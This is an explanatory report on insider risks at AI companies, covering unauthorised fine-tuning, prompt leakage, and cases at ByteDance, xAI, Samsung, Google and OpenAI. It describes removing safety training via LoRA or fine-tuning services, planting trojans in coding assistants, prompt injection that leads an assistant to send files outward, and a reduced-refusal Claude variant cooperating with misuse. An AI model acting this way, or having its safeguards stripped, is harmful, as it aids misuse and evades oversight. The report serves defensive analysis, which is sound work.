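# Unauthorised fine-tuning and data leakage through prompts as insider risks at AI companies

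## What counts as unauthorised fine-tuning and as leakage through prompts

An insider is an employee, contractor or other person with legitimate access to a company's systems. Insiders at any large company may copy files or damage equipment, but a company that builds AI models faces two further risks. The first is unauthorised fine-tuning, in which an insider retrains a model without approval, so that it behaves differently from the one the company thinks it is running. The second is leakage through prompts, the text people type into an AI system. An insider can paste confidential information into another firm's chatbot or get an assistant inside the company to reveal it.

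A language model's weights, a very large set of numbers learned in training, determine how it behaves. Fine-tuning changes that behaviour by training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. AI companies do this routinely. A fine-tuning run is unauthorised when the people entitled to approve it did not approve its purpose, its data, its starting model or how the result was used. Leakage through prompts happens when text that a person gives to a model, or gets from one, carries confidential information to people or systems not permitted to have it.

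### One model from first checkpoint to release

Suppose a company spends some months training a model on web pages, books and code. As training proceeds, the software saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. The last of these, the base checkpoint, can continue a text plausibly but hasn't been trained to follow instructions or to refuse dangerous ones. The few people who handle it are the team that ran the training and the engineers who maintain the computing cluster and its storage.

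Fine-tuning produces many more checkpoints. Researchers train copies of the base checkpoint on sample conversations, then use reinforcement learning, in which people or software score the model's answers and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Safety training, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests, is part of this stage, so until it is finished the company is working with models that lack it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, warns that models in development may not yet have completed safety and alignment training.

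The next stage is review, for which the company deliberately makes a version without safeguards. Testers cannot find out how much a model knows about viruses if it refuses to discuss them. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company trains a variant of each production model it tests that refuses less often, sometimes called a "helpful-only" model. Testers use it to measure dangerous capabilities and to play the part of knowledgeable users in automated tests. Anthropic generally keeps it out of everyday coding and advice work. OpenAI has also run models with reduced safeguards in its internal cybersecurity tests, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. A company may well have a copy of its best model on its servers that has been trained not to refuse requests.

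The form of approval varies with the size of the run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That requirement is unlikely ever to apply to a researcher's two-hour experiment on a small model, and each company has to decide at what size between the two a run needs sign-off.

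After review, staff start using the model, usually well before customers do. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts this internal period at weeks or months. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch, and Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available internally from 24 February 2026 before announcing it on 7 April. Some models are never released, and Anthropic has no current plans to release the one it calls Model 2 (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). At this stage much of the workforce may be able to prompt the model, often through an internal assistant, an AI tool for staff that can search or act on the company's own documents and systems. On release, customers can prompt it too, and some can fine-tune it through a paid service without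 holding the weights.

Three levels of access run through all of this, and Delaney and colleagues want companies to count the people at each:

- Prompting lets a person put text in and read what comes out.
- Fine-tuning access lets a person submit examples and get back a changed model, while the weights stay on the company's machines.
- Access to the weights lets a person copy the model and run it elsewhere.

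A very large number of people can have access at the prompting level. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, used Anthropic's models through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. The filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on that traffic, because a flag intended for internal use had switched them off, along with the logging. Those filters are separate from the model, so disabling them did not require changing its weights.

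Companies guard the weights most closely. When announcing stronger protections, Anthropic explained that anyone who obtained its weights could use its models without the safeguards it applies in deployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same point about stolen weights in general. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to the weights. Its guidance on frontier model security describes a stricter design in which nobody has standing access to critical systems and each person must ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason.

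Fine-tuning access is riskier than it looks, because a person who cannot copy a model's weights may still be able to change its behaviour. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites work by Zhan and colleagues, who removed the protections from a closed model using only its fine-tuning service.

### Full fine-tuning, adapters and system prompts

Most of a language model's weights are stored in large tables of numbers called matrices. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. For each one, the computer must also store how the error would change if that weight changed, and usually two running averages, so fine-tuning takes several times the memory needed to run the model. It produces a new checkpoint as large as the original, which is 140 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each.

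Adapter fine-tuning leaves the original matrix W alone and trains a small correction to it. In the common method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, the correction is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with

W′ = W + BA.

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold 262,144, or one for every 256 in W. At that ratio, the adapter for the 70-billion-weight model takes up about half a gigabyte. The full model must still fit in memory during training, so a laptop is not enough, but training now has to track updates only for the small matrices. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* reports that Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model with public weights, for under $200 of computing.

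Anthropic limits the rate at which data can leave sensitive environments, which makes copying multi-terabyte weights slow and easier to notice. A half-gigabyte adapter is harder to spot because it could be any dataset or software package. But an adapter is useless without the model it was trained for, so taking one out of the company achieves little unless the underlying weights are public or also stolen. A more awkward possibility is that an insider loads an adapter onto a model inside the company. This changes the model's behaviour but leaves the base checkpoint on disk identical to the approved one, so checking that file alone would not reveal the change.

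Unlike either kind of fine-tuning, a system prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged. It is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's text. Anyone with access to the configuration can read it, and deleting it ends its effect at the next conversation. Fine-tuned behaviour is present in every copy of the changed weights, cannot be identified by reading them, and can override the system prompt. When Anthropic tested the reduced-refusal variant of Claude Opus 4.6, the variant rarely refused even where the system prompt told it to. Under the reporting standard proposed by Delaney and colleagues, a helpful-only model falls within scope, but updating a system prompt does not by itself call for a new risk assessment. An unapproved change to a system prompt can still do considerable harm to users, but it is a different kind of violation, and the evidence for it is much easier to read.

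### Four cases of unauthorised fine-tuning

The cases overlap. A person who trains away a model's refusals has often also started a run that nobody approved.

The clearest case of unauthorised fine-tuning is a run the company did not approve, such as an engineer using spare computing time to fine-tune its newest checkpoint to write marketing copy for a friend's start-up. The resulting model may be harmless, but the engineer is poorly placed to know. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, points out that fine-tuning for harmless capabilities, such as general skill in science, can also produce dangerous ones.

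An approved run on unapproved data is harder to detect because its owner, budget and sign-off are all genuine. For example, a team might have permission to train a support model on public manuals, and one member might add real customer complaints because they improve the model's answers. Approved runs also depart from their plans unintentionally. Delaney and colleagues mention at least two incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained against its models' written reasoning.

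Unauthorised fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. A researcher tired of refusals might train a copy of the model on a few hundred examples of compliance and share it with colleagues. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* calls this anti-refusal training and notes that "uncensored" versions of many open models are already public. The training may affect more behaviour than intended. Anthropic lightly fine-tuned a version of Claude to refuse less in classified government work, and found through testing that in some cases it cooperated with apparent misuse beyond what the company had meant to allow. A copy shared informally would not get this testing.

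The last case is the insertion of hidden behaviour, known as a backdoor or trojan. For example, a developer might train the company's coding assistant to write login code with a flaw the developer knows how to exploit whenever a file contains an odd phrase. Otherwise, the assistant works normally. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, describes such trojans as dormant during normal testing and active only when the trigger appears. Its example is a network intrusion detector trained on poisoned data, which lets through any attacker who puts the trigger in the traffic.

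### Three routes of leakage through prompts

In the familiar outward route, an employee pastes confidential text into an outside chatbot to have it summarised or debugged, which puts the text on another company's servers. Depending on its terms and the type of account, the provider may store the text for a time or train on it. A personal account usually isn't covered by any contract the employer has signed. AI companies have an extra reason for concern, because the provider may be a direct competitor and the text may be training code. Data loss prevention (DLP) software inspects outgoing text or files and warns, blocks or logs when they look confidential.

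Information can also leak within the company, to a colleague who should not have it. Suppose the internal assistant can search every shared drive, and a new employee asks it why a product launch slipped. The answer draws on a legal memo meant for six people. The assistant may have searched with its own broad permissions without checking the employee's. Or a careless sharing setting may have left the memo open to the whole company for years, unnoticed because nobody knew where to look. Either way, the employee has gone beyond their need to know, the rule that people see only what their work requires, and may not realise it. Because the information never left the company, software that monitors outgoing traffic would not detect the leak.

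The last way data can leak is through the model's weights. If a team fine-tunes a model on confidential contracts, the model may later reproduce passages from them. Anyone allowed to prompt the model might then see those passages, because the access lists on the original files do not carry over to the model. The support team that added real complaints to its training folder carried out unauthorised fine-tuning and also made this kind of leak possible.

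Prompt injection can produce the same losses but starts with an outsider. The attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document. An assistant reads them while doing a job for an employee and follows them, for instance by sending files to an outside address. The employee has broken no rule. If a staff member plants the instructions in a shared document, it is an insider case.

### Malicious, careless and conscience-driven insiders

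A malicious insider means to harm the company or to profit at its expense. Delaney and colleagues list personal grievances, misguided ideology, and espionage or sabotage for a foreign state among the possible motives. A careless insider wants to get the work done and ignores a rule or never learned it. A conscience-driven insider knowingly breaks a rule because they believe the company is doing something wrong. They might take test results to a regulator or a journalist, or retrain a model to behave in a way they think is safer. The law protects some of these disclosures but is much less likely to protect the retraining.

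These are differences of intention, but computer systems record actions. An engineer who pastes unreleased safety tests into an outside chatbot might be preparing to sell them, rushing to finish a slide deck, or drafting a complaint to a regulator. The audit log, the record of who did what on a system and when, would have the same entry in each case. Anthropic's definition of "sophisticated" insiders depends on their job rather than their intention. It covers insiders who have lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

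Nearly every suspicious act also has an innocent counterpart in ordinary work. Researchers start runs and abandon them the same day, and Delaney and colleagues describe internal models as changing rapidly through short-lived variants. Test teams remove safeguards to measure the worst case. Anthropic deliberately trains misaligned models, including some trained to sabotage or deceive, to check whether its monitoring catches them. Someone who found one of those models on a server could not tell from its behaviour whether it came from a colleague's experiment or an attack. They would need a lineage record, which links a model version to its starting checkpoint, data, code and training run, and to the person who approved it.

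## Known cases at AI and technology companies

No AI company has publicly confirmed that an insider fine-tuned one of its released models without approval. In the nearest public cases, ByteDance accused an intern of tampering with training code, and xAI twice reported unapproved changes to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok. Cases in which insiders took information are better documented, because several led to criminal charges and prosecutors had to produce dates, file counts and log entries.

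### Training code at ByteDance

The intern worked on the commercial technology team at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and had access to the code and computing cluster that his colleagues used to train research models. According to the company, he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources, and in June and July 2024 he wrote and altered code to disrupt their training runs.

ByteDance dismissed him in August, so it must have identified him within about three months, but it has not explained how. The case became public only in October, when posts on Chinese social media claimed that he had disrupted thousands of chips and cost the company tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those figures seriously exaggerated and said the tampering had affected a research project and none of its commercial models. In November it sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million).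 He reportedly denied responsibility and said somebody else had interfered with the code after he left. The public account is based on ByteDance's statements, not a court's findings.

The intern allegedly interfered with his colleagues' authorised training runs. He did not start a run of his own, so this was not fine-tuning. The case is still relevant to unauthorised changes to models, because altered training code can make an approved run on approved data produce the wrong model. At ByteDance the result was disrupted training, which researchers notice because they are waiting for the results. If an insider changed the code so that training still appeared to succeed, colleagues would have much less reason to look.

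### Grok's system prompt at xAI

xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, and its chatbot Grok also replies to posts on the social network X. In February 2025 an employee who was able to edit Grok's system prompt added an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users found the instruction within days, because Grok would repeat its system prompt when they asked about it. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that the employee had made the change without asking anyone and said that the company had reversed it. He put it down to a newcomer who had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, and he announced no penalty.

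At about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone edited the prompt for the version of Grok that replies on X. Grok then began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Users noticed within hours. The next day, xAI said that the edit had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, broken internal policies and bypassed the company's review process for prompt changes. xAI did not name the person responsible, explain their motive or say what happened to them.

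The company said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where anyone could read and comment on each change. It also said it would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

How much the second measure adds depends on how xAI implemented it. The company already had a review process in May, and someone bypassed it. A rule that employees must seek review is weaker than a system that blocks unreviewed prompts from loading. Publishing the prompt lets outsiders spot odd instructions, but they have to trust that Grok is using the published text.

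xAI admitted the change in both cases, so there is no dispute that they happened. Both were unusually easy to diagnose because each involved a written instruction that could be found. If the employee in February had instead fine-tuned the same preference into the model, users might still have noticed slanted answers, but neither questioning Grok nor publishing its prompts would have revealed the cause.

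### Samsung staff and ChatGPT

In March 2023 Samsung's semiconductor business began allowing staff to use ChatGPT. Within about three weeks, three employees had entered confidential material into it, according to a report that month in Economist Korea, a business magazine. The employees were entitled to work with the material and hid nothing. One pasted in source code from a faulty program to find a fix. Another submitted code for identifying defective equipment and asked for improvements. The third submitted a transcript of a recorded meeting to get minutes.

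All three fit the description of careless insiders, though "careless" may be a little harsh for people using a tool their employer had just approved. Samsung has not described how it noticed the prompts. It immediately capped each prompt at 1,024 bytes, or about 170 words of English, and opened disciplinary investigations. The cap makes it tedious to paste in a whole program, but it does not stop someone from entering a password or the name of an unannounced product.

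By early May Samsung had gone further and barred generative AI tools from company devices and internal networks. In a memo reported by Bloomberg, Samsung told staff that data sent to outside AI services was stored on external servers and was hard to retrieve or delete. There is no public evidence that Samsung's code reached a competitor or appeared in answers to other users, but the company had lost control of the text and could not determine what consequences, if any, would follow.

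### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding's case provides the most detailed public account of how a large technology company can fail to detect an insider threat. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on software that helps chips run machine-learning jobs efficiently. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), his job gave him authorised access to confidential information about Google's data-centre hardware, the software that managed it and the AI models it supported.

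Between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023, Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files from Google's network to a personal cloud account. The Wire China, which reported on the trial, puts the total at more than 14,000 pages, of which prosecutors said 2,425 contained trade secrets. The files described Google's custom AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a single supercomputer. During the same period Ding accepted a post as chief technology officer at a Chinese start-up called Rongshu, and by the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, without telling Google about either.

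Google nearly caught Ding in December 2023, when its security staff noticed that he had moved 66 files to another personal account. Because some of the files contained information about employees, the staff suspected that he might be planning to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator interviewed him by video on 8 December. Ding took the call in China at 1 a.m. local time, and the investigator later testified that the room was very dark. Ding said that he had no other job and no plans to leave, and he signed an affidavit stating that he had deleted any confidential material. The investigator closed the case, although Google's logs already contained records of his much larger uploads from the previous year.

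Ding resigned on 26 December. Two days later he tried to open a string of internal documents, including some he had no permission to view, but this did not expose him either. He was exposed by a tip from outside the company that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investors' event in Beijing. Google suspended his network access about an hour after receiving the tip. Its investigators only then searched his activity history and found the uploads, just over nineteen months after the first one.

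Google's response did not stop Ding from entering the campus on a guest badge the next morning and deleting thousands of the exported files from his work laptop before Google locked it remotely. The logs recorded the deletions, so investigators could still establish what he had done. Google referred the case to the FBI on 5 January 2024, and agents searched his home the following day, one day before his flight to Beijing.

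Google's security staff gave the jury two reasons for missing the uploads. The first was the volume of employee activity. The Wire China reports that the company's logs capture about 3 trillion data points of this activity a day and that the software tracking uploads and downloads records six million events a day. At that rate, it would have logged about two billion events over the period of Ding's uploads. His roughly 1,200 documents would account for fewer than one in a million of these if each counted as one event. The second reason was that Ding copied the material in a way that removed the identifying details the monitoring software used to recognise confidential documents.

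A third failure involved a Google system that, according to the indictment, raises an alert when an employee's building badge and network connection are in different places. A colleague used Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China, which should have produced that mismatch, but Google did not flag it, according to The Wire China. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official who follows such cases, told the publication that Google's handling of the insider threat was "horrific".

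Google's own labelling may have made the problem worse. Poritz (2026) reported in *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* that, according to Ding's lawyers, more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue and some carried no confidentiality notice. The jury convicted Ding despite this argument, but broad access and missing labels make monitoring harder. When almost every employee may open a document, a record of someone opening it is weak evidence of misuse, and software that looks for confidentiality labels will miss documents without them.

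The jury heard different accounts of Ding's motives. Prosecutors pointed to presentations in which he told investors that he could copy and improve Google's system. The defence said the files were personal notes that he kept to retain knowledge of his work. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the alleged secrets to anyone. In August 2022 Rongshu's chairman asked him whether Google's internal library was covered by confidentiality rules. Ding replied that the documents were covered, but that a person's knowledge was not once they had left the job. This distinction is difficult to apply to someone who is still employed and has hundreds of the documents in a personal account, though many engineers would accept some version of it.

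On 29 January 2026, the jury took about three hours to find the former Google engineer guilty on all fourteen counts, seven of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). Economic espionage requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* cites his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote about helping China build computing infrastructure.

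Judge Vince Chhabria found the evidence of such intent insufficient and acquitted Ding of the espionage counts in August. He called the case "the rare criminal trial where the government managed to obtain a conviction" without enough evidence on one element of the crime, according to Miller (2026), in *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*. Part of the difficulty was that the uploads charged as theft ended in April 2023, and Ding did not apply to the talent programme until late that year. The seven theft convictions stand, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. The same article credits Google with detecting the theft, which overstates the company's role, given the testimony about the tip.

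On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Each theft count had a maximum sentence of ten years. Ding must also pay a fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000. He is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

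### The Ghandali indictment

Google's monitoring worked better in a case that federal prosecutors made public in February 2026. They charged Samaneh Ghandali, her sister Soroor Ghandali and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, with stealing trade secrets from Google and other technology companies. All three were engineers in Silicon Valley, and both sisters had worked at Google. The alleged secrets concerned processor security and cryptography rather than AI models. Prosecutors say the defendants moved files to an outside messaging service and to one another's work devices, and that some of the material went to Iran.

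In August 2023 Google's internal security systems flagged Samaneh Ghandali's activity, and the company revoked her access. She then signed an affidavit saying that she had not shared confidential information outside Google, which prosecutors allege was false. They also allege that she later copied another company's secrets without transferring any files, so software that monitors file transfers would not have recorded it.

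The indictment does not prove these accusations, but the early events it describes resemble what happened with Ding four months later. In both cases, Google's systems raised an alarm and the company obtained a signed assurance from the employee. Google also cut off Ghandali's access, but it accepted Ding's assurance and closed the matter, even though its own logs would have contradicted him. An affidavit is useful evidence if the employee is later found to have lied, but investigators need other evidence to establish the lie.

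### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, on 9 October 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room that executives used for confidential meetings. He is charged with one count under the Wiretap Act, a US law against secretly intercepting conversations, and faces up to five years in prison.

The Alfozan case mainly concerns a microphone in a meeting room, but it may have begun with OpenAI's internal productivity agent. Only executives and their assistants could reserve the room, but Alfozan had access to the agent. Gioino (2026) reports in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* that, about six weeks before the recorder appeared, Alfozan allegedly asked the agent which meeting rooms held six or more people, which of those hosted high-powered meetings, and where external partners usually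 met. An FBI agent's affidavit presents these questions as the way he chose the room.

Investigators found more prompts in a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife, who has not been charged. Someone used that account in the last week of September for help building an audio recorder. The FBI attributes those prompts to Alfozan partly because the account shared identifiers and network addresses with his own.

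Prosecutors say he put the recorder behind a television on or about 28 September. Staff found it on 30 September, and OpenAI began working with the FBI. Cameras elsewhere in the offices had recorded him near the room on ten days that month. By 5 October the room had its own camera, which filmed him checking behind the television that day. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) captions an image from that day as showing him planting the device, but this conflicts with the affidavit's dates, since staff had found the recorder five days earlier. Also on 5 October, security staff searched a bag he had left in a printer room and found a second recording board with his wallet and ID.

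It is not publicly known whether his questions to the internal assistant raised any alert. Gioino asked OpenAI but had not received an answer. According to the public account, somebody found the recorder by hand, and the prompts then helped investigators reconstruct a plan.

The wording of the questions alone probably could not have justified an alert. An employee arranging a customer's visit might ask where partners usually meet, and a new manager might ask which rooms hold six. Each answer could be harmless and available to most of the staff. The questions look sinister alongside a hidden recorder, but a monitor reading them in August would not have had that evidence. Combining them with other signals, such as repeated visits to a corridor where the person had no business, might have helped, but it would have meant tracking everyone's movements and questions together, which many employees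 would reasonably dislike.

Prosecutors later broadened their allegations against Alfozan. According to the FBI agent's affidavit, OpenAI had made a forensic copy of the recorder's memory card but found no readable files, so in October it was unclear whether the device had captured any conversation. By late November, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), investigators said they had found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, at least one of which involved representatives of a foreign government. They also reported finding AI-generated transcripts, which he had allegedly sorted by date and content. A device planted on 28 September and found two days later could hardly have made so many recordings. If the allegations are correct, the recording probably went on for much longer than the original complaint suggested,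 and nobody at OpenAI noticed.

Alfozan's lawyer, David Rizk, disputes the portrayal of his client as a spy. In a motion for release, he wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which draws on CNBC's reporting. Prosecutors replied that the motion wrongly presumed their investigation was complete. They have not charged Alfozan with theft or espionage.

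Much of the argument in court so far has been about whether Alfozan would flee. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered him held without bail in October because of a "significant" risk that he would not appear, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October, and the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to cover a bond of any amount. On 24 November, Tse approved his release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Alfozan must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. He is responsible for half the bond, and three long-standing friends guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI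 Case* (2026).

The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, citing his extensive communications with Saudi officials. The court set a hearing for 3 December. Tse's remark was about the evidence presented on bail and was not a finding on guilt.

### A civil suit that turned on what the new employer knew

Companies also take these disputes to civil court, often by suing the rival that hired their former staff. xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that it had obtained xAI's confidential information through former xAI employees. In June 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed the suit and did not allow xAI to amend it again. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had failed to allege plausibly that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information. A ruling of this kind does not settle what the individuals did, because an employee can take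 files without the new employer requesting them or knowing about them. The table below therefore omits the suit.

### How the insiders came to light

Samaneh Ghandali is the only one of these insiders whom automated monitoring clearly exposed. Monitoring also flagged Ding's smaller upload in December 2023, but the inquiry that followed did not uncover the larger theft. An outsider later tipped off Google about Ding. Users found xAI's changes by talking to Grok, and OpenAI's staff came across a device behind a television. ByteDance and Samsung evidently worked out who was responsible, but neither has explained how.

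Logs were far more useful once someone knew whom to investigate. Google's records showed Ding's uploads, his attempts to open restricted documents and his deletions. In Alfozan's case, the FBI used prompts, network addresses and camera footage. A company that keeps good records may therefore be able to reconstruct in detail a violation that it had no realistic chance of noticing at the time.

| Case | Access held | Act | How it came to light | Time to discovery | Consequence | Proved or alleged |
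|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance intern, 2024 | Team's training code and cluster | Tampering with training code | Company identified him; method not public | About three months at most | Dismissal; suit for 8 million yuan | Alleged by ByteDance; he reportedly denied it |
| xAI, February 2025 | Grok's system prompt | Instruction to ignore certain sources on Musk and Trump | Users asked Grok about its instructions | Days | Change reversed; no penalty announced | Admitted by xAI |
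| xAI, May 2025 | Grok's system prompt on X | Instruction on a political topic | Users saw irrelevant answers | Hours | New controls; person not named | Change admitted; motive unknown |
| Samsung staff, 2023 | Source code and a meeting recording | Confidential text entered into ChatGPT | Company learned of it; method not public | About three weeks at most | Prompt cap, disciplinary inquiries, then a ban | Press reports and a staff memo |
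| Linwei Ding, Google | Documents on AI chips and data centres | Uploads to a personal account | Outside tip, after Google had closed an earlier inquiry | Nineteen months | A year in prison less one day | Seven theft convictions, under appeal; acquitted of espionage |
| Samaneh Ghandali, Google | Documents on processor security | Files moved to outside services | Google's security systems | Flagged in August 2023 | Access revoked; indictment in 2026 | Alleged |
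| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | Offices and internal assistant | Hidden recorder, after questions about rooms | Staff found the recorder | Two days for the recorder; about six weeks after the questions; possibly longer for other recordings | Arrest; one Wiretap Act count | Alleged |

The table includes only violations that somebody discovered and publicised, and the chance of that varies enormously between kinds of violation. Suppose that half of all hidden recorders at AI companies lead to a public case, but only one in 10,000 confidential pastes into a chatbot does. One public case of each would then suggest about two recorders and 10,000 pastes. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, so the number of cases in the table is a very poor guide to how common each kind is.

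The discovery times are also likely to be too short, because the average leaves out people who have not been caught. It includes Ding's nineteen months because the tip eventually came, but would exclude someone who began copying files in the same week and is still undiscovered. The accounts also lean towards the United States and suspected foreign links, because federal prosecutors publish detailed documents and newspapers follow such cases closely. Dismissals for pasting code into a chatbot usually don't lead to an indictment or press coverage.

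The lack of a confirmed public case of unauthorised fine-tuning is weak evidence that it has not happened, because such incidents are especially likely to stay out of public view. The insider can work on the company's own machines without removing a file or giving an outsider any reason to complain. If the company finds the altered model before release, it can delete the checkpoint and discipline the researcher without disclosing the incident.

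## Surveys and traffic counts of what staff put into prompts

Employee surveys and traffic counts, in which security software records what employees send, are better evidence than publicised cases of how often employees put confidential material into outside chatbots. Estimates of how much AI use involves sensitive material still range from about 1% to 40%, largely because the people producing them count different things.

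### Five counts by security companies

Five companies that sell monitoring software have published large counts of their own customers' traffic. LayerX's *Enterprise AI and SaaS Data Security Report 2025* uses data from a browser extension, and Harmonic Security's *What 22 Million Enterprise AI Prompts Reveal About Shadow AI in 2025* (2026) is also based on browser use. Netskope's 2026 Cloud and Threat Report and Zscaler's *ThreatLabz 2026 AI Security Report* are based on traffic passing through the companies' cloud security services. Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* draws on software that follows data as employees move it between applications.

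| Count | Sample | Unit | What counts as sensitive | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerX | Browsers at client companies; no sample size given | Employee, paste or file, depending on the figure | Personal or payment card data | 77% paste data into AI tools |
| Harmonic Security | 22,458,240 prompts and uploads in the US and UK, 2025 | Instance of sensitive data | Harmonic's own categories, including code, legal and financial material | 579,113 instances |
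| Netskope | Client traffic, October 2024 to October 2025 | Violation of the client's data policy | Whatever the policy covers, mostly source code, regulated data and intellectual property | 223 violations a month at the average organisation |
| Zscaler | Client traffic, June to December 2025 | Attempt stopped by policy | Whatever the policy covers, such as names, national ID numbers and source code | 410 million violations on ChatGPT |
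| Cyberhaven | 222 companies, 2025 | Interaction with an AI tool, such as a prompt or paste | Whatever the client's rules mark as sensitive | 39.7% of interactions |

Harmonic's total works out to about 2.6 instances per 100 prompts and uploads. The average organisation in Netskope's data sent about 18,000 prompts a month and had 223 violations, or about 1.2 per 100 prompts. For a company whose staff sent 100,000 prompts a month, Netskope's rate would mean roughly 1,200 incidents and Harmonic's 2,600. Cyberhaven's would mean nearly 40,000, if each prompt is one interaction.

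Different definitions of sensitive data probably explain much of the gap. Cyberhaven uses each customer's own labels. It excluded customers that label all their data as sensitive, but would still include a company that labels nearly all of it that way. Harmonic looks for particular kinds of content, and code made up 30% of what it found. LayerX's definition would miss most of what an AI company fears losing, because an engineer could paste an entire training script without including anyone's name or card number.

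Uploaded files are much more likely than prompts to contain sensitive information. Harmonic Security's *GenAI Data Exposure* (2025) reports it in nearly 22% of files and 4.37% of prompts from the second quarter of 2025. LayerX found personal or payment card data in 40% of files uploaded to AI tools.

Security Boulevard's *Almost 10% of GenAI Prompts Include Sensitive Data* (2025) reports that Harmonic found sensitive information in 8.5% of prompts in 2024. The drop to about 2.6% in 2025 may be due mostly to differences between the samples rather than to employees becoming more careful. The 2024 sample was only tens of thousands of prompts, while the 2025 total includes 6.2 million prompts to translation and design tools, which seldom contained anything sensitive. Without those tools, the 2025 rate is about 3.5%.

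Zscaler's 410 million is the largest number but the least useful for measuring leakage, because it counts attempts to send sensitive data to ChatGPT that a customer's policy blocked. The total also depends on how often software sends requests. Zscaler recorded another 242 million violations for Codeium, a coding assistant. Such tools can send the surrounding code automatically as a developer types, so one developer might produce many violations in an afternoon without deciding to share anything.

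Netskope's count, by contrast, is probably too low, because it includes only what a customer's policy detects, and half of organisations had no enforceable data policy for AI tools. About 3% of AI users broke policy each month at the average organisation, but 13% did in the top quarter of organisations, with 2,100 violations a month.

### LayerX's 77%

LayerX found that 45% of employees use AI tools and that 77% paste data into them. It calls the 77% a share of "users" in one place and of "employees" in others, but it can't be a share of all employees if fewer than half use the tools. TechRadar's *Watch out* reads it as a share of the 45%, which gives

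0.45 × 0.77 ≈ 0.35.

On that reading, about 35% of employees paste something into an AI tool. The something could be a paragraph from a public website.

LayerX's figure for personal or payment card data is 22%, but its base is less clear. After giving the 77%, LayerX adds "of which 22% paste data containing PII/PCI" (personally identifiable information and payment card data). If this is a share of the people who paste, it amounts to about 8% of employees (0.35 × 0.22). If it is a share of everyone who uses AI tools, as TechRadar presents it, it amounts to about 10% of employees. It could also be a share of pastes, in which case it does not measure how many employees made them.

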